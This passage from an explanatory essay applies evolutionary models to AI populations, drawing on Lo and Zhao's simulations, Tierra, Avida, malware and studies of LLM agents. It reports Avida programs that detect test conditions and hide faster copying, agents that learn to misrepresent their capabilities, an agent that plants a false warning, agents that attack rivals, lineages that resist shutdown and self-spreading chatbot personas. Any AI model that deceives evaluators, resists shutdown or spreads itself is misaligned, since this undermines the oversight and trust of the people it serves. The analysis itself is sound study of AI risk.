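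Some help does not run short in this way. One engineer who repairs a faulty set of weights can fix a million copies as easily as ten. Help with shared software could therefore keep its value as AI systems multiply, while help with hardware and electricity would not.

### Why people might stop targeting their help

People already act to keep AI systems they like. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to shut down the older GPT-4o. Users protested, and within days the company agreed to keep GPT-4o for paying customers, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

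This fits Cowen's expectation that people will copy the AIs that please them. But an AI can please people without serving them. If users rescue flattering systems more often than useful ones, selection will favour flattery, and s could be low even though users have strong preferences.

Finding out which systems deserve help also takes work. In Lo and Zhao's model, some people evaluate AI systems and help the ones that deserve it, while others help at random. If everyone benefits equally from better AI, those who evaluate do extra work for no extra benefit. Careful targeting is then a *public good*, and selection among people eliminates it.

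With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and no autonomous restoration, more than 71% of people would have to target their help perfectly to sustain any service, if the rest helped at random. If careful people could keep some of the benefit for themselves, perhaps because the systems they checked served them better, targeting could spread, but only if enough people were already doing it. With fewer, AI systems would provide too little service to make careful evaluation worth the effort.

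Clover may show what happens when one partner needs the other's service less. It feeds carbon to soil bacteria and gets nitrogen in return. In *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) grew clover with soil from plots that had received nitrogen fertiliser for 33 years and from unfertilised plots nearby. The plants' preferred bacteria were about a third as common in the fertilised field soil. A low-quality genetic type was more than 28 times as common in the root nodules of plants grown with that soil. The fall in the number of partner bacteria and the fall in their quality each explained about half of the benefit the clover lost.

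One possible cause is that fertilised plants are less selective about which bacteria they reward, though the experiment didn't test this. *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* describes models in which soil nitrogen has little effect on cooperation as long as plants keep punishing poor partners, and cites a field study that also found little effect.

Lo and Zhao's pessimism about human targeting seems weaker than their argument about AI. They treat careful targeting as an inherited trait that changes over human generations of 25 to 30 years, but people can change their minds within a day. People can also fund inspectors through taxes, as they do for food safety, so that nobody avoids the cost. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result. The remaining political difficulty is getting people to agree to fund the inspectors and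 keep them accurate.

### How much service people would need

Selection may preserve some service to humans, but less than people need. To study this, Lo and Zhao assume that the human population has a normal growth rate, which AI systems raise when they serve people and lower when they don't. They also assume that both effects become stronger as AI becomes more common relative to people.

If these effects can grow without limit, people need an aligned share of at least:

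required share = harm / (benefit + harm)

Here "harm" is the effect of a unit of self-directed activity, and "benefit" is the effect of a unit of service. If harm and benefit are equal, half of AI activity must serve people, far more than the 20% that restoration can sustain in the earlier example. If the harm is a ninth of the benefit, the required share is 10%. With perfect targeting, hA/hH must then stay below about 0.10 rather than 0.20.

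Between these limits, people would lose slowly, perhaps without noticing why. At a ratio of 0.15, selection would still favour an aligned share of about 5%, so some systems would keep maintaining power lines or treating patients. But in Lo and Zhao's equations, the human population eventually falls to zero if the AI population can outgrow it without human help.

The result is different if AI can't restore itself at all. As the human population shrinks, people can repair fewer AI systems. Failures then reduce the AI population too, and the human population recovers. In one simulation, the two populations rose and fell this way even though the aligned share never reached the required level. Complete dependence therefore protects people from elimination even when it doesn't make AI serve them enough.

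When AI has some restoration capacity of its own, early luck can decide the outcome. In the simulations, a larger human population could offer more help, which encouraged more service. Two runs began with the same conditions. In one, five failures in the first human generation slowed AI growth, which gave the human population time to grow until the aligned share passed the required level. In the other, there was only one failure, and AI expanded too quickly and the human population declined. Across 1,000 runs, people passed the required level within ten human generations 52% of the time.

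The assumption about human growth is the least convincing part of the model. Lo and Zhao assume how AI affects the size of the human population instead of deriving it from how people work, earn or raise children. Birth rates are also a poor measure of whether AI serves people well, since people in rich countries often choose to have fewer children. The required share is therefore better evidence that a little service may not be enough than it is of the amount needed.

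*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) is more optimistic. It treats governance as a force that stabilises a mutually beneficial relationship and looks for conditions that keep coexistence stable. Lo and Zhao instead examine whether selection would preserve the behaviour that makes the relationship beneficial.

### Rewards in normal times

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these formulas. For example, Lo and Zhao found no suitable record of shared failures from which to estimate p. They therefore drew 400,000 combinations of values from illustrative ranges, assuming that AI had no restoration capacity of its own. The favoured aligned share exceeded the required share in only 2.4% of the combinations.

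Making any one of four ranges more favourable to people raised this percentage to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and changing all four raised it to 99.7%, so the result depends on several conditions at once. These percentages aren't the chances of human survival, because the ranges are guesses.

When people also gave the systems they helped a regular reward worth 20% of normal output, the proportion rose from 2.4% with rescue alone to 36.4%. Rewards that meet the earlier condition for full service work even on a lineage that can restore itself. This supports Cowen's emphasis on contracts, although Lo and Zhao model a simple payment, not a contract that an AI could negotiate or break.

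But rewards have to keep up with what AI systems earn elsewhere. Suppose an agent gives up a tenth of its normal earnings to serve people fully, and people pay it $1 a day for good service. If it normally earns $5 a day, serving costs it $0.50, so the reward more than covers the loss. If it earns $20 a day, serving costs it $2, and selection would no longer favour full service even if the reward were perfectly targeted. Economic independence can therefore weaken the reward even if the agent never learns to restore itself.

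### When people depend on AI

People also lose influence if they can't manage without the systems they are supposed to discipline. In another appendix, Lo and Zhao model a choice between relying on AI and keeping the ability to do without it. Independence lowers people's reproduction by some fraction in normal times but protects them when AI fails. Selection favours a share of independent people equal to the chance of such a failure in a human generation divided by that fraction.

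If the chance of AI failing is 10% and staying independent of AI costs 30%, a third of people stay independent. If AI becomes more reliable and the chance falls to 3%, only a tenth do. Lo and Zhao assume that the penalties people can impose on AI weaken in proportion to the share who stay independent, so in their model more reliable AI gradually reduces human control without anyone deciding to give it up.

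In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that economies, states and cultures have reliably served people's interests only because they needed people to take part. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and work has more reason to keep them healthy and educated than one funded by taxes on AI profits. Their argument doesn't require AI systems to copy themselves or seek power, because the kind of competition Hendrycks describes would be enough.

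### What happens after control ends

Suppose people use their control over copying to fill the population with systems that serve them, and then lose that control. Lo and Zhao show that the population's history doesn't change which behaviour selection favours afterward. If people's help no longer gives the systems that serve them an advantage, the most self-directed type still present eventually takes over. Removing every fully self-directed system beforehand would limit the damage, but only until mutation or retraining produced new ones.

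With c = 0.05 and no targeted help, a lineage that always serves people makes 5% fewer copies than a self-directed one in each normal generation. If shared failures are rare, its size relative to the self-directed lineage falls to 0.95^50, or about 0.077, after 50 generations. If each AI generation lasts six months, those 50 generations take 25 years, or one human generation.

This loss could be hard to see at first. If 99% of systems served people when control ended, about 88% would still do so after 50 generations, but only about 37% would after 100. Someone who looked at the population 25 years after control ended might conclude that it had stayed safe by itself, even though the systems that served people had already lost most of their original numerical advantage.

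If people set up accurate rewards before they lose control, the systems that serve them have an advantage from the start. Setting up the rewards later means those systems have to recover from a smaller share, which can take longer the longer people wait.

Most of Lo and Zhao's other results assume that AI populations adopt the favoured behaviour immediately, although Lo and Zhao find that this gradual adjustment can take many human generations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* shows that selection alone can be arbitrarily slow when the best behaviour starts out rare. Systems that learn and pass on what they have learned don't have to wait for a rare type to spread, so they could stop serving people much sooner once doing so brought no reward.

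## Population size, generation time and heritability

In Lo and Zhao's example, systems that serve people lose most of their numerical advantage over 50 generations, or 25 years. If each generation lasted an hour, this would take about two days. Selection can fail to change a population if copies don't resemble their parents, or if there are so few lineages that their survival depends on luck.

### The breeder's equation

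Animal and plant breeders predict the result of one round of selection with a short equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The *selection differential* is the difference between the parents' average and the population's average, counting each parent once for every copy it leaves. *Heritability* is the share of that difference that reappears in the copies. The *response* is the resulting change in the population's average.

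Suppose the agents in a population try to copy themselves before a planned shutdown in 20% of tests on average. Agents that do this more often also leave more copies, so the average among parents, weighted by their number of copies, is 24%. The difference between these averages, called the selection differential, is 4 percentage points. If heritability is 0.5, the response to selection is 2 points, and the next generation's average is 22%. If heritability is zero, the average stays at 20%, however many extra copies the self-preserving agents make.

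The selection differential equals the first term of the Price equation, cov(w, z) divided by mean w. The breeder's equation replaces the transmission term with a single number, heritability. This works only if copying doesn't push the whole population in one direction, which is doubtful for AI.

### Measuring heritability

A researcher could estimate heritability by measuring a disposition in many parents and their copies, then plotting the copies' scores against the parents' scores. The slope of the best-fit line is the heritability. If parents that differ by 20 points have copies that differ by 10, the heritability is 0.5.

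This requires knowing which system came from which. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) built family trees from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Developers don't always record a model's parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a way to infer it, but the method assumes no intermediate model is missing.

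Laufer and colleagues found that 15% of fine-tuned models had a different licence from their parent and 23% had a different listed task. Related models had more similar descriptions than random pairs, but siblings, which share a parent, resembled each other more than they resembled that parent. Random copying errors would make them resemble the parent more. Developers seem to make similar changes to whatever model they start from, such as dropping languages other than English.

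A shared change of this kind needs its own term in the breeder's equation. In the example above, selection raised the average rate of self-preservation by 2 points. If retraining also lowered every copy's rate by 3 points, the average would fall overall from 20% to 19%.

Licences and task labels are weak evidence about values. *Inherited Weights* (2026) argues that a fine-tuned model gets its opinions and cultural defaults from the base model's pretraining, and that hidden behaviours planted in the base model can also persist through fine-tuning. If so, values could be quite heritable among fine-tuned versions.

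Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed one preference through ten generations. They extended Cloud and colleagues' owl experiment into a chain, training each new copy of the original model only on number sequences from the one before. When asked to choose an animal, the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The owl-preferring model that started the chain mentioned them every time, its successor 55.6% of the time and the tenth generation 21.1%. After the large drop at the first step, each generation kept on average about 90% of the previous one's rate.

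These averages come from three lineages, two of which the researchers picked for producing plenty of usable training data, so a typical lineage might lose the preference sooner.

The experiment also showed that measuring heritability from behaviour can underestimate it. When the researchers removed the model's default system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls altogether, but its internal activity was still shifted towards that of the owl-loving models. An estimate of heritability based only on behaviour in that setting would have been zero, even though the lineage still carried the trait.

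Researchers could test whether agents inherit a disposition through their weights or their notes by swapping the notes between lineages. Biologists similarly move eggs between nests to separate the effects of genes and upbringing. If agents still resisted shutdown with another lineage's notes, the tendency probably came from their weights. Timing would matter, because a new copy starts with its parent's notes but gradually adds its own.

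### Why a million instances can count as one

A million instances of one model have identical weights, so they do not differ in any trait that the weights fix, and selection among them cannot change that trait. If one instance made ten times as many copies as the others, it would only add more of the same weights. When the company replaces the model, the trait changes in every instance at once. The million instances are therefore a single unit of selection for such traits, though they could be a million separate units for traits stored in their notes.

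Biologists handle this with the *effective population size*, Ne. This is the size of an idealised population in which chance would matter as much as it does in the real one, and it is usually smaller than the actual number of individuals, N. *From Bad to Good* used the number of individuals that left offspring in each generation of its simulated populations, which gives an upper limit on Ne.

By that measure, even a large family of models can have a small effective size. Laufer and colleagues found 147 models in the family of IBM's Granite 3.1. The base model had 18 direct descendants, but only two of those had descendants of their own.

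### Chance and selection

The *fixation probability* of a new variant is the chance that it eventually takes over the whole population. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, give the standard formula for asexual copies, which Gustave Malécot and Motoo Kimura derived:

fixation probability = (1 − e^(−2 × Ne × s / N)) / (1 − e^(−2 × Ne × s))

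Here s is the selection coefficient, and the variant starts as one lineage out of N. The table assumes that Ne equals N.

| Number of lineages | No advantage | 5% advantage | 5% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 24% | 16% |
| 10 | 10% | 15% | 6% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | practically zero |

If five companies each had one flagship model, a 5% advantage would hardly affect which one took over. Among 1,000 lineages, the same advantage makes a variant about 95 times as likely to take over as one with no advantage. Selection starts to outweigh chance when the advantage, s, is larger than about 1/(2Ne), where Ne is the effective population size. Ne must therefore be more than about 10 for a 5% advantage and more than about 500 for a 0.1% advantage.

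Even in a huge population, about nine out of ten new variants with a 5% advantage die out. Most disappear in the first few generations, when a few unlucky shutdowns can remove every copy. But a large population produces more new variants. If ten variants with this advantage appeared at different times, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one took over.

A low effective population size removes much of this benefit. If 1,000 lineages had an effective size of only 100, perhaps because most of them never made copies, the chance that a single variant with a 5% advantage would spread to the whole population would fall from 9.5% to about 1%.

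The standard formula also assumes a constant population size. Joshi and colleagues show that a variant with an advantage is more likely to take over if its spread also makes the whole population larger. For example, an agent might discover a cheaper way to rent servers and share it with every other agent. Its rivals would benefit equally, but the growing population would make chance less important. Growth helps most while the variant is still rare and could easily die out by chance.

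### How long selection takes

If a variant has an advantage of s, the ratio of systems that have it to systems that don't grows by a factor of 1 + s in each generation. For the variant to go from 1 in 1,000 systems to half of the population, this ratio has to grow 999-fold. With a 5% advantage, that takes log(999) / log(1.05), or about 142 generations.

| Advantage per generation | Generations needed | If a generation lasts a year | A week | An hour |
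|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 694 | 694 years | 13 years | 29 days |
| 5% | 142 | 142 years | 2.7 years | 6 days |
| 50% | 17 | 17 years | 4 months | 17 hours |

Shorter generations speed up selection only if the advantage per generation stays the same. Suppose a disposition lets an agent make 5% more copies over a week. If the agents copied themselves every hour instead, the same weekly advantage would be only about 0.03% per generation, and the disposition would still take 2.7 years to spread.

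Agents that have to earn the money for each copy would probably have fairly long generations. With the 60-day generations in the earlier break-even example, a trait that gives a 5% reproductive advantage would take about 23 years to spread from 1 in 1,000 agents to half of them. A worm that hijacked computers could copy itself much more often, so selection among worms could be much faster.

Lo and Zhao found even longer delays when they simulated what happens after people stop controlling copying. They began with 101 types of system that served people to different degrees, ran 40 generations with penalties for self-directed behaviour and rewards from people, and then removed both. In three versions of the simulation, the population took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to get close to the behaviour that selection now favoured. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is 12 to 45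 human generations.

It takes this long because types close to the best one are almost as fit. In the earlier insurance example, selection favours lineages that serve people 20% of the time, but a lineage that does so 30% of the time grows only about 0.2% more slowly per generation. If the 20% lineage started at a thousandth of the 30% lineage's size, it would need about 3,600 generations to catch up.

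The first results after control ended were a misleading guide to the final outcome. Average service stayed at 87% or more in all three versions over the first human generation, but selection eventually reduced it to 48%, 38% and 20%.

If developers update a system every few months, conditions are unlikely to stay the same for hundreds of its generations. Changes in prices, customers and hardware would alter which behaviour was fittest long before the population reached it. With hourly generations, though, Lo and Zhao's 600 to 2,200 generations would take about one to three months, if the fitness differences per generation stayed the same.

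### Base models, fine-tuned versions and agents

Selection could act very differently on base models, fine-tuned versions and agents. Gilestro (2026) notes in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that Hugging Face hosted more than three million models by 2026, most of them versions or combinations of a few base models. The other numbers and the generation times in the table are rough estimates.

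| | Base models | Fine-tuned versions | Agent configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Perhaps hundreds, with a few leaders | Millions | Potentially many millions |
| Generation time | Months to a year | Hours to weeks | Minutes to days |
| Copying fidelity | Low for weights, higher for methods and data | Fairly high | Exact for copied files, lower once notes change |
| Source of variation | Design choices, new data, chance in training | New training data, merging of models | New instructions and memories, a change of model |

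Selection has little time to act on base models. At one generation a year, a 5% advantage takes 142 years to spread, and developers will have changed their methods many times by then. Fine-tuned versions are numerous enough for selection to outweigh chance, but people still choose most of the versions that get copied.

Agent configurations are numerous and have short generations, so selection without human choice could act fastest on them. This selection would mainly change the traits stored in their instructions and notes. Values in the weights would change only if the agents used different models or fine-tuned their own.

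*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates selection among agent configurations through imitation. Each of its 512 users chooses a model and gives it general instructions, and less successful users tend to copy more successful ones. Some configurations also change at random, so the population keeps fluctuating around a favoured mix instead of settling on a single type.

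### Too little error and too much

Without such random changes, selection eventually runs out of differences to act on. If 1,000 agents start as two variants and copy themselves perfectly, the better variant can replace the worse one, but no further evolution follows. Hintze (2026) therefore concludes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that only copies its own weight file can replicate but cannot evolve.

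Selection may even favour exact copying. Most changes that have any effect are harmful, so lineages that copy themselves accurately tend to leave more working copies, even when a few errors would help them adapt later. In living things, chance and the resources that accurate copying requires keep the mutation rate above zero. Hintze points out that a language model could reduce its own rate to zero. Such a lineage would do well until conditions changed, and would then need its notes or help from people to adapt.

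Too many errors also prevent adaptation. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen described an *error threshold*, beyond which selection can't preserve even the fittest variant. If Q is the share of its copies that contain no errors, and it makes 1 + s times as many copies as its rivals, it persists only if:

Q × (1 + s) > 1

For example, suppose an agent has a 5% advantage that depends on 100 lines of instructions, and a mistake in any line removes the advantage. If the agent rewrites the instructions for each copy and gets each line right 99% of the time, about 36.6% of its copies have all 100 lines right. Multiplying 0.366 by 1.05 gives about 0.38, which is below 1, so the variant disappears. It would survive only if the agent made fewer than about one mistake in 2,000 lines. Copying the file directly would easily meet that limit.

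Hintze tested very small models that each wrote a 1,791-byte program for training their successor. In three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 offspring were exact copies. Every copy with an error failed to reproduce, so a model needed about 1.4 offspring on average to leave one that worked. When the program also included comments, which the computer ignores, a model with an error in one comment still reproduced, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the error. An agent's notes are probably more like the comments than the code, since a reworded sentence rarely stops a system from running.

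The threshold applies to single dispositions too. If 10% of copies lost a disposition, the systems that had it would need to make about 11% more copies than the others to keep their share of the population.

Training a successor on a model's output causes another kind of error, because the successor learns from a limited sample. Gilestro shows that, in the simplest case, this sampling is mathematically the same as genetic drift in a finite population, with training examples in place of individuals. Rare behaviours disappear first. If a model shows a disposition in one reply out of 10,000, there is a 37% chance that a training sample of 10,000 replies will contain no example of it.

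A small amount of new data can restore a lost behaviour. In Gilestro's model, ten real examples per generation preserve 95% of the original data's diversity, however many model-written examples accompany them. The paper also cites evidence that about 250 documents can install a rare behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest are trained on twenty times more data than the smallest. A few people or agents could therefore introduce a new variant into a very large lineage.

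Developers can also combine variants by merging models, which asexual organisms can't do. When Gilestro averaged the fine-tuning of three small specialist models, the merged model answered 65% of questions correctly, compared with 59% for the best specialist. But in a separate six-generation experiment, lineages that had to merge every generation kept up for the first three, then fell from 65% accuracy to 27%.

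### Learning and deliberate search

A population can also adapt before its fittest lineages take over. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao's companion paper, compares three mechanisms. In *Darwinian* evolution, each lineage's behaviour is fixed and only its share of the population changes. *Lamarckian* evolution adds learning that systems pass on to their copies. In *agent-directed* evolution, systems also create modified versions of themselves and keep the best one before they learn.

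The paper's model can represent a choice between two hosting companies. In each generation, one company shuts down every agent it hosts, while agents at the other multiply. The fastest-growing lineage divides its agents between the companies in proportion to each one's chance of being the safe one. Suppose the first company's chance rises from 40% to 60%. One agent in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the new 60:40 split, and the rest keep the old 40:60 split.

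Lo and Zhao measured how long the population took to recover 99% of the growth it was losing by dividing its agents badly. They assumed that learning closed 10% of the remaining gap each generation, and that a single modified version could close up to half of it.

| Mechanism | Average number of generations |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one modified version per generation | 6.2 |
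| Agent-directed, ten modified versions per generation | 3.9 |

The companion paper proves this ranking only for learning that is fast enough and for populations that must get very close to the best behaviour. Learning must close more than a fraction 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap in each generation, where Δ is the growth advantage of the lineage that already behaves correctly. In the example, Δ is about 0.081, so learning must close more than 7.8% of the gap in each generation.

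If it closes only 1%, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations, longer than selection alone. Weak learning can slow adaptation because it improves the old lineage just enough to delay its replacement. The comparison also leaves out mutation. If no system started with the new split, selection alone would never produce it, but learning still could.

A more important assumption is that systems learn the behaviour that makes their lineage grow fastest. An agent that learned from customer ratings might learn a different behaviour, and faster search would only make it do so sooner. In Lo and Zhao's companion paper, selection can still correct the population if another lineage has the fastest-growing behaviour, but this can take a long time. If the other systems learned to divide their agents 55:45 instead of 60:40, a lineage that used the 60:40 split would grow only about 0.5% faster per generation,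 and would need roughly 1,800 generations to go from one system in 10,000 to half of the population.

In this model, a "wrong" target is one that reduces reproduction, and it could be what people want. If people kept training agents to accept shutdown, learning could keep most lineages accepting it even though they would leave more copies by resisting. How long learning could delay the spread of resistance would depend on how much accepting shutdown reduced the number of copies. If it reduced an agent's copies by 20%, a lineage that escaped the training could grow from one system in 10,000 to half of the population in about 41 generations.

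## What self-copying programs have done so far

The estimate of 41 generations depends on a made-up 20% reproductive disadvantage. But researchers have watched real selection among self-copying programs since the early 1990s, first among tiny programs in sealed computers and more recently among language-model agents.

### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. Thomas Ray, a biologist, started it with a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. About 375 programs soon filled most of the memory. A routine called the "reaper" then made room by deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors moved up the queue. Tierra also flipped bits at random during copying, which changed about 3% to 8% of copies of the original program.

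A program's fitness in Tierra was the number of copies it left before the reaper deleted it, so Tierra met all three of Lewontin's conditions without anyone scoring the programs or choosing the parents. Ray still influenced which programs did well, because he decided how to divide processor time. If every program got the same amount, short ones had an advantage because they had less to copy. He could remove this advantage by giving longer programs more time.

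The first parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop. A program in Tierra found its own end by looking for a marker. In one mutant, a single flipped bit turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and left the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring could still reproduce if they were near a complete program, because Tierra let programs run one another's code, though not overwrite it. They also had only 45 instructions to copy instead of 80.

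Some programs evolved resistance to these parasites, and some parasites evolved ways around the resistance. Later, "hyper-parasites" made the parasites copy hyper-parasite code and drove them extinct. Close relatives of the hyper-parasites evolved to reproduce only in groups, and then cheaters invaded the groups.

Ray hadn't designed any of this into the original program. The parasites' dependence on other programs' code spread because it let them copy themselves with less computation, not because they intended to exploit other programs. Tierra is therefore good evidence that exploitation can evolve without a motive.

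### Avida and the organisms that played dead

Avida is a later system of the same kind, in which programs can get extra processor time by solving small problems. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, tried to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He was studying how they responded to harmful mutations, and faster copying would have confounded the results.

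Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria paused the system and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. He deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise anyway. He had been using the same inputs in every test, and the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. Certain tasks sped up the programs' copying, and the programs evolved to do these tasks only some of the time. A program that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster afterward. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage in the main environment and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

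All three conditions were met here too, and the test itself began to affect fitness. The programs evolved a way around Ofria's first fix, although Boudry and Friederich doubt that deception could build up while designers were responding to it. But Ofria could rerun the system as often as he liked, and his last fix worked.

These experiments can't show how likely the same thing is among AI agents. The programs had no understanding of the world and nothing much like a final goal, so the experiments show selection acting on behaviour, not on values. Researchers had also designed the programs' environments to make evolution easy. Tierra's language, for example, had only 32 instructions. Ray calculated that an older language for competing programs, which seemed to have about ten, had about 100 billion when he counted the numbers attached to them as part of each instruction.

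### Computer viruses and worms

Ray made his language small because ordinary machine code is "brittle", meaning that almost any random change produces a program that doesn't work. He wrote in 1991 that computer viruses and worms could replicate themselves but, fortunately, couldn't evolve. He kept Tierra on a simulated computer partly in case ordinary machine code could evolve after all, since an evolving virus could be very hard to eradicate.

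Computer viruses and worms easily meet two conditions for natural selection, inheritance and unequal reproduction, because copies inherit their code and some spread much further than others. They barely meet the condition of variation, because over decades of malware most of the useful changes have come from the people who write it. Some viruses change their own code, but usually to hide from antivirus software rather than to gain new abilities.

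Boudry considers computer viruses the closest thing we have to feral AI. A new virus has an advantage until defenders recognise it, and then they catch up long before it has infected every computer. This arms race has never produced a truly catastrophic outcome. He expects much the same if AI systems escape, with well-behaved AIs helping to hunt them down, though he accepts that the escaped systems would probably be very hard to eliminate completely.

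The history of malware is good evidence that a program can copy itself for decades without causing a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about evolution, because malware has hardly evolved without human help. *Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, 2026), an essay about agents that copy their instructions and notes, argues that viruses copy themselves easily but can't adapt, whereas a language-model agent can solve problems as they come up, and its files can change a great deal without breaking it.

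*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai et al., 2026) gives some evidence that agents can produce useful variation. In its experiments, agents bid against each other for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went. Across 50 scenarios and six models, the agents drifted toward misrepresenting what they could do, even where honest bidding was viable, because deceptive strategies carried over better to new tasks. The agents did not copy themselves, so this was learning rather than natural selection. But if such agents did copy themselves, they could pass on changes that already worked.

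The reply doesn't fully answer Boudry, because defenders can use language models too. But it does mean we can learn little from the history of malware about which side would adapt faster.

### Populations of language-model agents

Since 2024, researchers have put language-model agents into simulations where they compete, reproduce or run short of food. Most of these simulations show how agents behave under pressure, but only a few could show whether a disposition spreads.

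In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game in which one agent gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. The higher-scoring half of the agents survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading advice from the survivors. The agents were told that only the top half would survive, so they could plan for it. Under the same selection rule, cooperation increased over ten generations among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o.

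Selection may not have caused these changes. A language model that writes the next generation's strategies may change them in a consistent direction regardless of which earlier strategies succeeded. Pilgrim and colleagues checked for this in their arithmetic market by removing agents at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, perhaps because the model that rewrote the instructions tended to add requests for careful working. With only ten runs, the rise wasn't statistically significant, but it was about half as large as the rise in the market that rewarded accuracy. In the Price equation, changes introduced by rewriting belong in the transmission term.

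The market that charged for tokens gives clearer evidence of selection, because accuracy fell there even though rewriting seemed to raise it. In eight of its ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from the same founder. This never happened when the researchers removed agents at random.

*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to an ecosystem. Twenty agents start on a grid, where they look for food, leave notes for one another and die after at most 100 steps. An agent with enough energy can reproduce, and its offspring inherit its scores for traits such as honesty and dominance, with random changes. Most agents cooperated, and aggression was rare. But one agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south, and wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted the others to stay away.

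Groups were most aggressive when food was plentiful, but those agents also had a longer memory than agents in the main version. Food may therefore not have been the cause, and the result may not contradict the idea that scarcity causes conflict. The main results are comparisons of behaviour across versions of the world, and they don't establish that average honesty or dominance changed over the generations.

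In one version of *TerraLingua*, the researchers encouraged all the agents to be creative. The agents wrote a lot of notes but neglected food and rarely reproduced. These populations died out after 108 steps on average, or about one lifetime, while populations with minimal guidance lasted 1,671. Every agent had the same instruction, so selection within a population couldn't remove it. If only some lineages had been told to be creative, those lineages would probably have disappeared quickly.

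Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave agents no instruction to survive or reproduce. GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced anyway, and their population grew exponentially over the 200 steps of the test. The researchers ran this test only with that small model because the growing population made it expensive. In another test, two agents were nearly out of energy and had no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the researchers described the situation as a game. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83% of trials. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials of each kind.

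Agents in these populations started with identical instructions, so selection had no inherited differences to act on. The researchers attributed the behaviour to pretraining.

In other simulations, researchers assign the agents' dispositions. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), agents have different moral types and their offspring inherit the type exactly, so selection can change how common each type is but can't produce new ones. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared populations of altruistic, selfish and mixed agents that shared a lake of fish. Altruistic populations did best when fish were slow to recover. When fish were plentiful, smaller models often lasted longer if they were selfish, because the altruists sometimes caught too little and starved.

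| Experiment | Variation | Inheritance | Reproduction depends on the inherited difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Yes | Partly, through advice | Yes, by the rules of the game |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, confirmed against random removal |
| *TerraLingua* | Yes | Yes | Possible but not established |
| *Why Are We Moral?* | Among founders only | Yes, exact | Yes, by design |
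| Masumori and Ikegami | In behaviour only | No | No |
| Ying and colleagues | Yes | No offspring | No |

All these agents lived in simulations, and none paid for its own computers. *OpenLife* (2026) instead runs agents in the open world, and the resources they get depend partly on what they do. It reports that agents rewrote their own identities and adapted to a hostile environment, but it doesn't list reproduction among their behaviours.

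### Personas that spread through users

In 2025, some chatbot characters began to spread outside the laboratory. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) went through hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners said they had "awakened" an AI. These characters, or *personas*, had similar interests, especially spirals and their own consciousness. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge from the start of April, mostly involving GPT-4o.

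Many personas encouraged their users to help create more of them. Users posted "seeds", short texts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", longer records meant to preserve a particular one. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half worked.

Users and personas kept writing new seeds, so there was plenty of variation, and inheritance was at least partial. Some texts presumably spread further than others, but nobody has measured whether this depended on the dispositions they produced. This is still probably the closest real case to the central claim about AI values, because a persona that urged its user to post seeds could get more copies than one that didn't, without any decision by OpenAI. But people did all the copying. A reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that many of them may have seen it as humanitarian aid to suffering beings,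 which would make it misguided altruism rather than parasitism.

Raymond Douglas argues in *Persona Parasitology* that selection acts on the text, not the persona. A persona might sincerely want to live peacefully with people while the text that produces it spreads by harming them, so talking to the persona about its values would be a poor way to judge the danger. He also expects the harm to depend on how the text spreads. If spreading depends on a long relationship with one user, selection should favour personas that keep that user well enough to come back. That pressure should be weaker if the text spreads through the training data of future models, because the user only has to upload it once.

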